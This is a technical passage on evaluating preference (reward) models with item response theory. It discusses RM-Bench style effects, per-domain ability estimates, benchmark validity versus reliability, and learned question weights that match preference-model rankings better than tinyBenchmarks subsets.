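A two-parameter item response model with positive discriminations ranks the test takers in the same order on every item. If preference model A has higher ability than preference model B, it has a higher predicted chance of judging each pair correctly.

The RM-Bench results contradict this. BTRM and SOLAR had almost the same average accuracy, so a single scale would predict nearly equal results for them on any group of pairs. But BTRM did far better than SOLAR when the right answer had the more elaborate style, and far worse when the wrong answer did.

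*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes the assumption by giving each model and each item a position in a shared space. A model's chance of success on an item depends on the distance between them, the model's overall ability, and the item's easiness. Two models with the same overall ability can then be good at different items. On RM-Bench, this method might place BTRM near the pairs with an elaborate right answer and SOLAR near those with a plain one.

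Land and Bikel found a milder version of the problem between types of test. They estimated one overall ability for each model, then a separate ability for each part of each benchmark. The six preference models did better than their own average on preference benchmarks, and worse on mathematics and other factual questions with multiple-choice answers. The differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability. One overall ability would therefore underrate how well these models predict preferences.

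Hofmann and colleagues got better results with one ability per benchmark than with multidimensional models or with a single ability across all six benchmarks. For preference models, a reasonable compromise is to fit each domain separately and report the results for each style or response source within it.

### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if repeating it with different items of the same kind gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what its user cares about. Item information is about reliability, because it shows how precisely a test measures whatever its items have in common. If a benchmark rewards the wrong thing, choosing its most informative items makes it a more efficient measure of the wrong thing.

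In the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues, the Llama-based preference models had the highest scores on RewardBench 2, so a pair that they got right and the Tulu-based models got wrong would look like an excellent item, with high positive discrimination. But PPO training with the Llama-based models produced worse policies, so for that use, getting the pair right indicated a worse preference model.

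*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference on a much larger scale, using results from 4,364 language models on about 21,000 benchmark questions. Preference models scored the same language models' responses to other prompts, and these scores gave a target ranking. The researchers then learned a weight for each question so that the weighted total would reproduce that ranking. They fitted the weights using smaller models and tested them on models with at least 30 billion parameters. The table shows the results when the target was one preference model's ranking for helpfulness.

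| Questions used | Correlation with the target ranking |
|---|---|
| All, with equal weights | 0.33 |
| Subset chosen by *tinyBenchmarks* | 0.32 |
| Subset chosen by metabench, a similar method | 0.33 |
| The single task most closely related to the target | 0.50 |
| All, with learned weights | 0.71 |

The two selection methods reproduced the full benchmark with fewer questions, as intended, but they also reproduced its poor match with the target. Learning the weights improved the match a great deal, though the target was the output of a preference model rather than the judgement of real users. With another preference model's ranking as the target, equal weights gave a correlation of 0.05 and learned weights 0.39, so reweighting can't fully make up for a benchmark that has little to do with the intended use.

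In principle, a developer could weight comparison pairs in the same way to predict how each preference model performs in practice, but there are too few results to do this reliably. Gutierrez and colleagues needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions when they added data without knowing which models would be most useful. Some groups of 20 models or fewer worked nearly as well, but the researchers identified those groups by looking at the outcomes. Malik and colleagues had 113 preference models for best-of-N and only 17 for PPO. With 17 results and almost 2,000 weights to set, a developer could match the results perfectly by chance.

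Choosing among a few domains is less ambitious and less prone to this problem. The most closely related task in the table gave a correlation of 0.50 without weighting individual questions. A developer with 17 preference models could still mistake luck for a real relationship, but would have only five or six domains to choose from.

Some pairs are worth keeping even though they provide no information in the IRT sense. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items, a large share of them about safety, because all the general language models gave the same answer. Such items can't help rank models that all pass them. But a developer would want to know if the next preference model scored a dangerous response above a safe one, so it makes sense to keep these safety pairs as a separate pass-or-fail check.
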